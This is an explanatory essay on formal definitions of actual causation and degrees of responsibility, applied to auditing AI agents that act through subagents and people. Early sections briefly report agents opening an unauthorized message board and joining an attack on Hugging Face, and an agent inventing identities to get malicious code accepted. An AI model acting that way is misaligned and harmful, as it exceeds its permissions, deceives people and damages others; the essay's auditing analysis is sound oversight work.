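# Actual Causation and Degrees of Responsibility as Measures of an AI Agent's Influence

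## What does it mean to assign an outcome to an AI agent that acts through others?

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it helped bring about, such as a spark and the fire that followed. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over how to define this relation. More recently, computer scientists have joined them with formal tests that use a precise description of how events depend on one another to determine whether one caused another. Extensions of these tests assign degrees of responsibility, so that a voter in a landslide is less responsible for the result than a voter whose ballot tipped a close race.

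The same methods apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by calling software tools, writing to people and other programs, and filing orders or requests. Its last action seldom produces the result directly. It may hand parts of the task to subagents (further agents that work on its instructions), run copies of itself, talk a person into approving something, or use a company's service. An intermediary is a subagent, copy, person or institution whose action lies between the agent's action and the outcome. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces the chain behind a harmful action from developer through operator, user, agent and tools to the action itself, and finds that no link is obviously responsible.

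AI agents already act through other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation shared a message board that one of them had opened without permission. Another agent directed much of the work there, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agent that opened the board, the one that organised the work and each of the 700 could each have caused the attack, and counting log entries does not determine which of them did. Agents can also act through people. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent invented identities to persuade a human maintainer to accept malicious code into a software project.

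Logs tend to show whoever carried out the final step. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a case in which Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, B runs a third party's add-on, the add-on calls an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or how the system selected the add-on. They propose measuring this gap by the fraction of actions for which the log preserves the whole chain and by the average length of chain that an auditor can recover.

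Better logging helps less than one might expect in identifying who originated an action. Nian and colleagues tested a checkpoint between agents and their tools that wrote signed, tamper-evident records, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The records identified the immediate executor and the session, but only part of the chain above them. In another experiment, the agents' text carried hidden statistical signals that let an auditor tell its authors apart without a log. With four to six agents, the method assigned between 82 and 87 percent of tokens (word fragments) to the right agent. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, attribution accuracy at the level of whole agents was 21 to 25 percent, compared with about 4 percent at best for the alternatives. Even perfect authorship attribution would leave the originator in doubt, because the method recovers who wrote which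 passage and in what order, but not who was instructing whom. The group tested its own tools and has not yet run a complete audit on a deployed system, so the results are evidence of feasibility and little more.

Asking the agents does not solve the problem. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) paired agents in risky decisions and found that their statements about responsibility had little relation to how far they had compromised.

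*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that in arrangements of this kind, neither the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, nor the subagent bears clear responsibility. The orchestrator has formal authority but sees little of its subagents' reasoning, while the subagent controls the action but lacks the wider context. This may well be right about accountability inside an organisation, but it does not follow that neither agent caused the outcome.

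### Four questions inside one word

"The agent had influence over the outcome" can mean at least four things, and a measure of one may be useless for the others.

Assigning an outcome to an AI agent that acts through others can mean that the agent's action caused the outcome, which is a yes-or-no question about the past. It can also mean that the agent contributed a good deal to the outcome, which is a matter of degree. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern 2018, first appeared in 2003) compares a candidate who wins by eleven votes to none with one who wins by six to five. Chockler and Halpern count every supporter as a cause of the victory in both elections, but assign each supporter less responsibility for the landslide, where several other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive. When the outcome is a sum of money or an amount of computing capacity, the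 question of contribution is how many units are due to the agent.

Blame depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, and the doctor may bear full responsibility for it in their sense, but he is perhaps not to blame if he didn't know the treatment could have this side effect. A court might instead consider what he should have known, and their definition of blame can use either standard. The definition deliberately leaves out the agent's intentions and the other actions open to him, so it is not a full moral judgement.

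The remaining sense concerns what the agent could still bring about. Baumgartner and Glynn, in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, distinguish an actual cause from a potential one, such as a backup that could have produced the effect but was not operating at the time. An agent that holds valid credentials for an entire budget but has spent none of it has caused no spending, contributed nothing to it and done nothing blameworthy, yet whoever oversees the budget may still worry about that agent more than any other.

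Assigning an outcome to an AI agent requires a causal claim about a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "the drought caused the famine", which concerns one drought and one famine, with "drowsy driving causes crashes", which concerns driving in general. The first is a claim about actual (or token) causation, and the second is about general (or type) causation. "AI agents drain shared computing pools" would be a general claim, and usage figures from many pools could support it. Averages can't establish whether one agent's instruction drew down one pool last Tuesday, because the agents might usually drain pools but have had no part in this case.

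### Causal models and the but-for test

Formal tests of actual causation work on a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest fire. One variable represents whether lightning strikes, another whether an arsonist drops a match, and a third whether the forest burns, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the fire variable equals the larger of the other two. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the fire variable equals the smaller. The equals sign works as it does in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse.

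Some variables get their values from outside the causal model, such as the weather or whatever led the arsonist to act. A setting of these background variables is called the context, and it determines what actually happened. Halpern prefers to keep the equations deterministic and represent uncertainty in the background variables. This approach also works for language models, which may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The context can include both the prompt and the random draws behind a particular answer.

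An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. The modeller replaces that variable's equation with the value, leaves every other equation alone and recomputes whatever depends on the change. This differs from learning that the variable had the value. *Counterfactual Spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) illustrates the difference with a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. Asking whether the student would have passed if forced to attend is different from asking whether they would have passed had we observed them attending, because a student who attends unprompted may also differ in diligence. The paper also argues that a theory of counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened) does not need interventions, but the tests of actual causation discussed here do rely on them.

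The simplest such test is the but-for test. In a given model and context, an action is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and intervening to replace the action with some alternative would have prevented the outcome.

Halpern argues that defining causes with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the model's equations describe what interventions would do, not which event caused which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the equations as expressing relations between variables, as in "how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows". Such a relation can hold even in a week when nobody waters the plant, so judging actual causation also requires the context.

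A causal claim also holds only relative to a model. Slightly different models of the same events can lead to opposite conclusions about what caused an outcome. Halpern counts this as a merit because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model describes the world better. This matters in practice for AI agents because the people who choose the variables will often be working from a log.

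### The grant case

A small example can carry most of the argument. A shared pool holds 100 units of computing capacity. Agent A tells an assistant, S1, to file a request. H, a human officer, releases 40 units if at least one valid request arrives. The outcome of interest is that 40 units leave the pool, whoever ends up using them. Let U be a background variable that equals 1 when A's task calls for more capacity. The equations are:

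- A = U (A gives the instruction when its task calls for it)
- S1 = A (the assistant files a valid request exactly when A tells it to)
- H = S1 (the officer approves if a valid request has arrived)
- G = 40 × H (G is the number of units released)

In the context U = 1, the equations give A = 1, S1 = 1, H = 1 and G = 40, and 60 units remain in the pool. To intervene on A's instruction, we replace A = U with A = 0 and keep the other equations. S1 then becomes 0, so H becomes 0, so G becomes 0, and the pool stays at 100 units. A's instruction is therefore a but-for cause of the release, although A did not act on the pool directly.

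Setting S1 to 0 also brings G to 0, but A stays at 1 because the instruction went out and the assistant merely failed to act on it. The same goes for setting H to 0. So A, S1 and H each pass the but-for test for all 40 units. Crediting each of them with the units that would not have left the pool without it gives a total of 120, three times the number that did leave. The but-for test therefore identifies all three as causes but doesn't determine how much each contributed.

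Suppose next that the auditor has only the kind of log that Nian and colleagues describe, which includes the request and the approval but not the instruction. The natural model then starts at S1 and treats the assistant's request as a product of background conditions. This model fits every entry in the log and gives the right number of units, but it has no variable for A, so A cannot appear as a cause. (Halpern's parallel is a model of a man's lung cancer with no variable for smoking.) Even a complete log would not be enough, because it records what each step did but not what the step relied on. H's rule is such that H would have refused without a request, but the auditor has to learn this from the rule itself, past refusals or an experiment.

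Halpern considers only models without feedback, in which no two variables each depend on the other. Agents that write back and forth influence each other, but a model of them can usually still meet this condition if every message has its own variable, which makes the model much larger.

The basic case is easy because there is a single path from A to the pool. Four variants make it harder:

- A instructs a second assistant, S2, as well, and either request would be enough for H.
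- An unrelated applicant, B, files a valid request of its own at the same time as S1.
- A further request arrives too late, after H has already released the units.
- A committee of eleven replaces H and decides by majority vote.

The but-for test already fails in the variant with applicant B, where H's equation now takes the larger of S1 and B, and both are 1. Setting A to 0 leaves B's request, and setting B to 0 leaves S1's, so the release happens either way and neither A nor B is a but-for cause. By this test alone, no applicant had any part in the release of 40 units from the pool. Likewise, no member of a unanimous committee is a but-for cause of its decision. The Halpern–Pearl (HP) definition, the best-known repair, looks for dependence while holding chosen other variables at chosen values. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) notes that the HP definition reduces to the but-for test when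 no variables are held.

### What a usable measure should do

The grant case suggests five practical requirements for a measure that assigns outcomes or resources to an AI agent. A single measure may not be able to meet all five.

- It should credit the originator. A must score above zero in the basic case, although S1 filed the request and H approved it. Otherwise delegation becomes a way to vanish from the account, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that attackers can design their operations with that in mind.
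- It should give zero to the uninvolved, which includes the applicant whose request came in after the units had gone. Being able to draw on the pool, or having tried to, belongs to the question of what an agent could still bring about.
- It should not change when an agent is split into parts. Whether S1 is a separate program or a routine inside A makes no difference to the pool, so it should make none to the total for A and its parts. A measure without this property would let an operator lower an agent's score by redrawing a diagram.
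- It should handle amounts. A release of 40 units and a release of 4 are different outcomes, and if the figures for all agents are to serve as shares, they have to add up to what was released.
- It should be computable from records that an auditor can realistically get: logs, written rules, perhaps a rerun of the system with one action changed. Where those records run out, the measure should yield no figure at all. Nian and colleagues allow for this in their checks on whether an agent kept to a policy, which can end in "undecidable" as well as in compliance or violation. If A's instruction is missing from the log, a score of zero for A would be a false finding of innocence.

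## When is an action an actual cause of an outcome?

The but-for test finds no cause when two valid requests reach the officer together. It also fails in a well-known story in which two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses the story as the standard example of preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have produced it.

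The but-for test is too strict because it compares what happened with only one alternative, in which the action is missing and everything else happens as it would without it. A definition can also look for dependence in other circumstances, called contingencies, but it has to restrict which ones it considers. Suppose Billy had not thrown. Then the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't, so the outcome depends on her throw. Without a restriction, the same reasoning would wrongly count Billy's throw as a cause, because the outcome depends on his throw if we suppose that Suzy had not thrown. The versions of the Halpern–Pearl (HP) definition differ in how they restrict the contingencies.

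### Three conditions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the original definition in 2001 and the updated one in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposed the modified version, which is simpler and easier to compute.

All three versions have the same outline. Write (M, u) for a causal model M in context u, and φ for the outcome. The expression [X ← x′]φ means that φ would hold after an intervention that sets X to x′, and ¬φ means that φ does not hold. X may be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

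- **AC1:** X = x and φ are both true in (M, u). In words, the cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** for some set W of other variables, some allowed values w and some alternative x′, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ is true in (M, u). In words, the outcome depends on the cause under some allowed contingency.
- **AC3:** no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. In words, the cause includes nothing superfluous.

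Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause of it.

A witness is a combination of W, w and x′ that satisfies AC2. An auditor who claims that an agent caused a release can support the claim with a witness, which anyone with the same causal model can recompute. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, so A's instruction, the assistant's request and the officer's approval are all actual causes in the basic grant case.

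### Which contingencies count

The original definition lets the variables in W take any values, not only their actual ones. To rule out Billy as a cause, it adds a sufficiency check. If we return X to its actual value and leave W at w, the outcome must still occur, no matter which of the remaining variables we also reset to their actual values. In symbols, if Z contains all the variables outside W and z gives their actual values, [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ must hold for every subset Z′ of Z.

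Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this check fails to rule out. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Loading a gun that nobody fired should not count as a cause of death. But in the contingency where B shoots and C does not, the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives otherwise, and the sufficiency check is also met. Similarly, if an AI agent passed a credential to a colleague who never used it, and a third agent obtained the release by a separate request, the original definition would count passing the credential as a cause of the release.

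The updated definition closes this gap by requiring that the outcome also occur when only some of the variables in W take their contingency values and the rest are left alone. If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, the prisoner survives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading the gun is no longer a cause.

Under the modified definition, we may hold the variables in W fixed while we change the candidate cause X, but only at the values they actually had. Halpern's reason is that when people argue that Suzy, not Billy, was the cause, they point to what actually happened, namely that her rock hit the bottle and his didn't. The restriction also makes the sufficiency check redundant, because when X and W all have their actual values, the outcome occurs as it did before.

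The 2025 paper *Causality Without Causal Models* extends the definition's three conditions beyond causal models to other theories of counterfactuals, including David Lewis's, in which a counterfactual is true if it holds in the possible situations closest to the actual one. The user still has to choose which possible witnesses to allow.

### The rock-throwing model step by step

A model with only the two throws and the bottle cannot separate Suzy from Billy, because the two throws enter the bottle's equation in exactly the same way. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for each rock's arrival. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are:

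- SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits if she throws it)
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0 (Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers has not hit)
- BS = the larger of SH and BH

Both children throw, so ST = 1 and BT = 1. It follows that SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

To test Suzy's throw under the modified definition, we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. Then SH becomes 0. BH would otherwise rise to 1, because Billy's rock would now hit the intact bottle, but we hold it at 0. With SH and BH both at 0, BS becomes 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The witness consists of BH, its value 0, and the alternative in which she does not throw.

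If we set BT to 0 to test Billy's throw, Suzy still throws, SH is still 1, and the bottle still shatters. Holding other variables at their actual values makes no difference, since none of those values prevents Suzy's rock from hitting the bottle, so Billy's throw is not a cause. It can't be part of a joint cause with Suzy's throw either, because her throw passes the test alone and AC3 therefore excludes his.

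The original and updated definitions give the same results but take more steps. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, they can use the contingency in which Billy does not throw. For Billy's throw, we use the contingency in which Suzy does not throw. The sufficiency check then allows us to reset BH to its actual value of 0, which leaves the bottle whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the check and is not a cause.

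The result depends on the extra variables. Halpern concludes more generally that to argue that one candidate and not another was the cause, we need a model with a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the outcome. He compares this to evidence in court that a bullet entered from the left and so came from one particular gunman. He also considers giving the bottle three values (whole, shattered by Suzy, shattered by Billy), but remarks that this borders on cheating because it builds the answer into the model. The "hits" variables are better because someone can check them independently. For the shared pool, the equivalent would be a record of which request the officer acted on.

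### The forest fire and parts of causes

The two versions of the forest fire example show a difference between the definitions that the rock-throwing example does not. In both versions, lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a match (MD = 1), and the forest burns.

If the fire needs both, each is a but-for cause, and all the definitions agree.

If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, the definitions give different results. Under the original and updated definitions, lightning is a cause because the fire depends on it in the contingency where nobody drops a match. The modified definition excludes that contingency because somebody did drop a match. With the match variable MD held at its actual value of 1, the forest burns with or without lightning, so lightning alone is not a cause. For the same reason, the match alone is not a cause either. But changing both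 prevents the fire, so lightning (L = 1) and the match (MD = 1) together are a cause. Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*.

He suggests that parts of causes under the modified definition often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. The older definitions have the advantage of giving the ordinary answer directly, while the modified one has the advantage of distinguishing two situations that the older ones treat alike. In the grant variant with applicant B, A's instruction and B's request are jointly a cause of the release under the modified definition, and each is part of that cause.

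Theorem 2.3 of Halpern's 2015 paper shows that if X = x is part of a cause under the modified definition, then it is a cause under both the original and the updated definitions. The proof moves the other members of the joint cause into W and sets them to their alternative values. Changing X as well then removes the outcome, as AC2 requires. Restoring X must bring the outcome back, because otherwise changing the other members alone would remove it, and the joint cause would not be minimal.

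The converse is false, because a cause under the original and updated definitions need not be part of a cause under the modified one. Halpern borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Brad Weslake. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights when at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and switches B and C are both at −1. Only B and C match, so A's position seems irrelevant. The original and updated definitions still count it as a cause, because if B had been at 1, the lamp would have depended on A. Under the modified definition, B has to stay at −1, and A's position is not even part of a cause.

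Adding detail to a model can also change whether an event is a cause, part of a cause, or neither. In the fire where either lightning or the match is enough, the modeller could add three variables for how it started: by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. With the "lightning only" and "match only" variables held at their actual value of 0, removing the lightning now removes the fire, so lightning becomes a full cause under the modified definition, and so does the match. If the modeller instead adds only the "match only" variable, and lets the forest burn when there is lightning or that variable is 1, then lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern defends this as a feature, arguing that someone who includes the variable must care whether lightning was involved. His defence is reasonable for a modeller with no stake in the answer, but an operator who wanted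 to clear its own agent could add one variable to the same effect while keeping every equation in the model true.

### The NESS test

The same problem arises in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. The but-for test is perhaps the most widely used test of causation there, but under it two wrongdoers could each escape liability by arguing that the other would have caused the harm anyway. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an alternative that Richard Wright developed into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that were together sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it.

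The test handles the version of the forest fire in which either lightning or the match was enough. Each was sufficient alone, so the set containing only lightning qualifies, and so does the set containing only the match, even though another sufficient set was present.

Preemption is harder for the test to handle. Halpern discusses Wright's example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning and drinking together look sufficient for death, and drinking alone does not, so the poisoning seems to count as a cause. Wright answers that it would be a cause only if Pamela had still been alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because once Pamela drinks the poisoned tea, she dies either from the poison or from something earlier. And if the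 set must include her being alive, perhaps it must also include that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. The test needs a definition of sufficiency, and Halpern doubts that anyone can supply one without something like a causal model.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, sketched such a definition. A set of events is *strongly sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome in every context and still guarantees it when we add any other facts about what actually happened. Suppose the model has a variable for whether Pamela died at the moment the poison would have killed her. Once we add the fact that she did not, the poisoned tea no longer guarantees her death, so the poisoning is not a cause. This version agrees with the updated HP definition on all the examples in Halpern and Pearl's paper. But if bad weather could have prevented an election, no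 set of votes guarantees a winner in every context, so the victory has no cause. Halpern avoids this problem by considering only a chosen range of contexts.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, found a further fault in that sketch. In one example, a trainee assassin loses his nerve and his supervisor shoots the victim instead. The death depends on the supervisor's shot. But in this model the victim dies whatever the trainee does, so the empty set of events already guarantees the death. Halpern's version therefore doesn't count the shot as a cause, because the shot isn't needed to guarantee the death.

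Beckers's own formalisation defines sufficiency one equation at a time. A set of actual values is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whatever values the other variables take. C = c is a *direct* NESS-cause of E = e if it belongs to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. C = c is a NESS-cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS-causes links the two. Suzy's throw is sufficient for her rock's hit, and the hit is sufficient for the shattering, so her throw is a NESS-cause of the shattering. Billy's throw is not, because no such chain links it to the shattering.

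Chaining can make the NESS test count too much as a cause. Suppose Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had broken the bottle. Her not throwing leads to her rock's not hitting, which helps to let Billy's rock hit and shatter the bottle. The plain NESS test would therefore count her not throwing as a cause of the shattering, a result Beckers calls unacceptable. His counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS) also requires the cause to make a difference to how the outcome came about. There must be some alternative to the cause that would not have led to the same outcome along the same chain, or along a shorter one made of the same variables. When Suzy throws, the chain runs through her hit alone. If she had not thrown, the chain would have run through Billy's hit as well, so her throw made a difference and counts as a cause. When she does not throw, the alternative chain (through her hit alone)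 uses only variables already on the actual chain, so her not throwing does not count.

### Where the tests disagree

The following table applies the tests to the cases so far, using the rock-throwing model with the "hits" variables.

| Candidate cause | But-for | Original HP | Updated HP | Modified HP | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, when the fire needs both | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
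| Lightning, when either is enough | no | yes | yes | part | yes |
| Suzy's throw | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no | no | no |
| Loading the gun that nobody fired | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Switch A, which matches no other | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The modified definition and CNESS seem similar here, but each can identify causes that the other does not. Beckers gives equations that fit the following story. A pool releases units if its main office is open and holds a request, or if its night desk acts. The night desk acts exactly when the main office is closed. The office is closed with an unread request inside, and the night desk releases the units. The request is not a necessary part of any set of actual events sufficient for the release, so it is neither a NESS-cause nor a CNESS-cause. Under the updated HP definition it is a cause, because the release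 would have depended on it if the office had been open and the night desk idle. The modified definition has a similar problem, since it counts the request and the office's closure as a joint cause because changing both prevents the release. Beckers also constructs a model with the opposite result, where an event is a CNESS-cause although no intervention on the other variables makes the outcome depend on it.

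The HP definition and the plain NESS test also differ on causal chains. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a patient gets his medicine on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor withholds a second dose that would have killed him. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's omission, and the omission causes the patient to be alive on Wednesday. Under the HP definition, Monday's treatment does not cause him to be alive, since without it he would have been ill but alive. Under the plain NESS test it does, because the test passes causation along every chain. So if an agent caused a subagent to act and that act caused an outcome, it does not generally follow under the HP definition that the agent caused the outcome, which has to be shown with its own witness.

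Whether an agent is a cause can also depend on the amounts involved. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes under every version of the definition. If it takes 50, each is a cause under the original and updated definitions, and the two are a joint cause under the modified one. If it takes 80, A is a cause under every version. B would typically count as a contributor in law, but it is not a cause under the modified definition, and under the older two its status depends on what A *could* have dumped. If A's only options were 0 and 100 kilograms, B is not a cause. If A could have dumped 40, B is a cause, because B's 60 kilograms would then have determined whether the fish died. An auditor of a computing pool who used the updated definition would therefore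 need to know what each agent could have drawn as well as what it drew.

### Normality

Some conflicts with common sense remain under all of these definitions. Halpern takes an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. An assassin has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Few people would say that the antidote caused the survival. But if one variable represents "no poison" and another represents "antidote", the victim survives if either equals 1, which is the same equation as for the forest fire in which either source is enough. Halpern concludes that no definition based on the equations alone can count lightning as a cause but not the antidote.

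Halpern solves this by adding a theory of what is normal. He draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how things could have gone differently, they tend to change what was exceptional rather than what was routine. A driver who leaves work at the usual time and gets home late blames the bad traffic, not his failure to leave ten minutes earlier. Halpern gives each "world" (a complete assignment of values to the variables) a rank, which is higher for stranger worlds, and AC2 may use only a contingency found in a world no stranger than the actual one. He considered requiring a world strictly more normal than the actual one, but then no voter would be a cause of a 6–5 victory if all voting patterns were equally normal.

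Considering normality can reduce the number of omissions that count as causes. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, one of them assigned to Billy, who is ill, and nobody treats him. Without normality, all 100 omissions are causes of his still being ill, provided the model has a variable for each doctor. With normality, only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause, because a world in which that doctor treats Billy is more normal than what happened, while a world in which an unassigned doctor treats him is less normal. A system with many monitoring agents raises the same difficulty, since any of them might have blocked a release, but most had no duty to watch that pool.

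In the antidote example, Halpern's 2008 ranks give 0 to a world with neither poison nor antidote, 1 to a world with one of them, and 2 to a world with both. He says that the witness, a world with poison and no antidote, is less normal than the actual world, which has antidote and no poison. But both worlds have rank 1, so the witness is admissible and the antidote remains a cause. A later version by Halpern and Hitchcock avoids this by allowing some pairs of worlds to be incomparable. If poison alone and antidote alone are such a pair, the witness is inadmissible and the antidote is not a cause. The verdict thus depends on whether the two unusual events are equally unusual or incomparable, which the story does not specify.

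Halpern acknowledges that normality may give the modeller too much freedom, since anyone who wants to deny that an action was a cause can rank the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. He replies that psychologists have identified what people treat as normal, including what is frequent, moral or conventional, and that the law has its own standards. For example, when a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, its weakness can be a cause of the death if the belt fell short of the legal standard. Otherwise, the death is blamed on the force of the crash.

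This reply narrows the modeller's freedom but does not remove it, because frequency, morality and convention can imply different judgments of what is normal. Under the modified definition, the witness for Suzy's throw is a world in which she does not throw, Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way, and his rock somehow fails to hit. A modeller could fairly call that world abnormal and exclude it. Suzy's throw alone would then have no witness, and the two throws would be a joint cause, with Billy's as much a part of it as hers.

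Halpern notes that considering normality can also reproduce the legal doctrine of intervening causes, in which a later person's wrongdoing can keep an earlier person's action from counting as a cause. If Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob maliciously throws a cigarette into it, the law does not treat Anne as a cause of the fire, although it would if Bob had merely been careless. An operator could use the same reasoning to clear an AI agent whenever someone later in the causal chain misbehaved. Some norms for AI agents are written down as permissions and approval rules. An auditor who relies on normality should use these where possible and report the verdict with and without them, so that readers can see how much it depends on the normality ranking.

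### No agreed definition

None of these definitions is generally accepted, and it is unclear what would settle the disagreement. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), which proposes two more definitions for systems that change continuously, concedes that nobody can show such proposals are sound, except perhaps by examples. Beckers objects that examples already have too much influence and prefers to start from principles, but he also rejects definitions that give the wrong answer in the Suzy example.

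Other researchers reject the common framework. In *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, Fatemi and Gowda (2024) argue that causal models require knowledge that is seldom available and interventions that are often impossible. For example, an Atari game has nearly 30,000 variables at each time step, and a player who loses a point has no causal graph of them. Fatemi and Gowda instead measure the lowest probability that an outcome will occur, whatever actions follow. Roughly, an event is a cause if it raises that minimum, the rise lasts until the outcome occurs, and the variables involved in the event contribute more to the rise than any others take away. Park and colleagues also do not accept the existing definitions as the final word on actual causality, and they cite authors who think there should be several definitions.

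Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is right, including his own, and writes that "the best we can hope to do is to show that it is useful". Usefulness is a fair standard for auditing AI agents too, provided the auditor chooses the definition, the variables and any norms before seeing who would count as a cause. The choice of definition can change the finding even when the equations and the log stay the same. In the grant variant with two applicants, A's instruction is not a cause under the but-for test, is a cause under the updated HP definition, and is part of a cause under the modified HP definition.

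## How are degrees of responsibility and blame calculated?

Chockler and Halpern assign each action a number between 0 and 1 so that a voter in a landslide gets less responsibility than a voter in a close race. They calculate the number by counting how many other things would have had to change before the outcome depended on the action.

### Counting changes

An action is pivotal if the outcome depends on it, given what everyone else did. The degree of responsibility measures how close an action came to being pivotal. If the action is not a cause of the outcome, its degree is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose actual values must be changed to make the outcome depend on the action. These changes must form a contingency that AC2 allows.

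In an 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch sides before a remaining supporter's vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each supporter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, who therefore have degree 1. The five who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory, so they have degree 0.

The modified HP definition needs a different formula because it does not let other variables change. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) again uses 1/k, but k is now the smallest possible total of the variables in the cause plus those the witness holds fixed. In the 11–0 election, the candidate loses only if at least six supporters switch, so any six votes form a joint cause. The witness holds nothing fixed, so each vote has degree 1/(6+0) = 1/6, as before. The two formulas also agree on the other elections.

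| Vote | Other votes that must change | Votes in the smallest cause | Degree of each winning vote | Sum for the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 6 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 501 | 1/501 | just under 2 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The two formulas can give different degrees because only the second counts variables held at their actual values. The witness for Suzy's throw holds one such variable fixed, the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Under the first formula nothing has changed, so Suzy's degree is 1. The second counts one variable in the cause and one held fixed, for a total of 2, so her degree is 1/2. An auditor who reports a degree therefore has to say which definition it comes from.

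### Nearness to being pivotal

Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The measure takes only the values 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so an action that was one change away from being pivotal scores half as much as one that was pivotal. The degrees also need not add up to one, as the last column of the table shows, so they can't serve as shares of 40 units of computing capacity without a further rule for dividing the units.

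The measure also ignores how many others were equally pivotal. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, although the second could reasonably claim less responsibility because ninety-nine other people voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern mention work on an alternative that uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

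In the grant variant with a committee of eleven, each member has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 if the vote is unanimous. A's instruction has degree 1, because without it there would have been no request to approve. The agent that started the process therefore scores higher than any of the people who approved the release. That order is right if the concern is who could have prevented the release alone.

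The degree of responsibility is more problematic when variables represent amounts, because it depends on how many variables change and not on the size of each change. Halpern describes an election in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the same candidate. If neither can split their block, only the larger voter is a cause, with degree 1. If they can split their blocks, the smaller voter becomes pivotal once the larger one divides the eight votes evenly. This changes only one variable, so the smaller voter has degree 1/2. The degree would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter controlled one vote and the larger one a thousand.

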